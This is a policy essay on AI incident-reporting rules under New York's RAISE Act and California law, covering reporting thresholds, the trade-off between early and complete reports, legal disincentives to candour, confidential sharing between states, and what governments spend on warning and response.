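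The law also regulates developers of models above a certain training size. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that this threshold misses many risks from AI agents and openly published models. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer would probably never see such an attack, so Matias and Zhang want reports from companies throughout the supply chain.

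### Early reports and the cost of candour

An early report gives a government more time but less information. Suppose the right response to a 72-hour report would avert 80% of the loss, but the report is so incomplete that officials choose the wrong response 30% of the time and avert nothing. On average, they would avert 56% of the loss. With a 15-day report, they would choose correctly 95% of the time, but the right response would by then avert only 40%, so the average would fall to 38% and the early report would be better. If the harm grew slowly enough that the right response at 15 days could still avert 75%, the average would be 71% and waiting would be better.

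A government can get most of both benefits by asking for a brief early report and a fuller one later. New York lets developers amend a report but doesn't require them to. The state's form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Responders would first want to know whether the incident is still going on and who else needs to act, but the form isn't required to cover either. The cause can wait for the later report, since a company's first explanation may be wrong, as Anthropic's was for its intrusions.

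Fear of legal trouble can lead developers to report incidents later and more vaguely. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records laws, but New York's office must consider passing them to the attorney general, who enforces the RAISE Act. In November the attorney general announced a dedicated team to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when an unrelated company has modified its model. That gives little protection to a developer reporting its own mistake.

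The White House's October statement may also discourage companies from reporting candidly. Anthropic had just reported the use of government systems, and the statement called that use "unauthorized and fraudulent". The threat of punishment may make companies take more care to prevent incidents, but it also gives them a reason to let lawyers rewrite a report before sending it. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file. In the example above, the 72-hour deadline would remain better than the 15-day one unless it led companies to withhold about a third of the reports they would otherwise make. A government could reduce that risk by penalising late or missing reports heavily and treating prompt ones leniently. Aviation already investigates near misses without assigning blame.

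Confidentiality encourages companies to report incidents, but it keeps their warnings from others who could use them. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's in 2028. These summaries may improve estimates of how common incidents are, but they will come too late to help anyone stop an incident. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states could then see a pattern sooner, though other AI companies still wouldn't know to check their own systems.

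### What governments spend

There is little public data on how governments divide their spending between warning and response. New York will fund its oversight office through fees on developers, but Fisher Phillips gives no total. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed spending $8 million a year on a national coordinator of capability reports, which would cover only warning.

Planning need not cost much. Mengesha and colleagues say they had only enough working hours to assess 13 capabilities. A full assessment would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations. If each rater spent 15 minutes on each combination, three raters would need about 1,400 hours in total, or roughly $140,000 at $100 an hour. But the assessment would only rank the capabilities, so a government would still have to estimate the cost of each one before dividing a budget.

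Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name the institution that would lead in each type of crisis and check which contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators they could reach in an emergency. Both steps need almost no new money. A warning programme would need the same information, because someone has to receive the warning.
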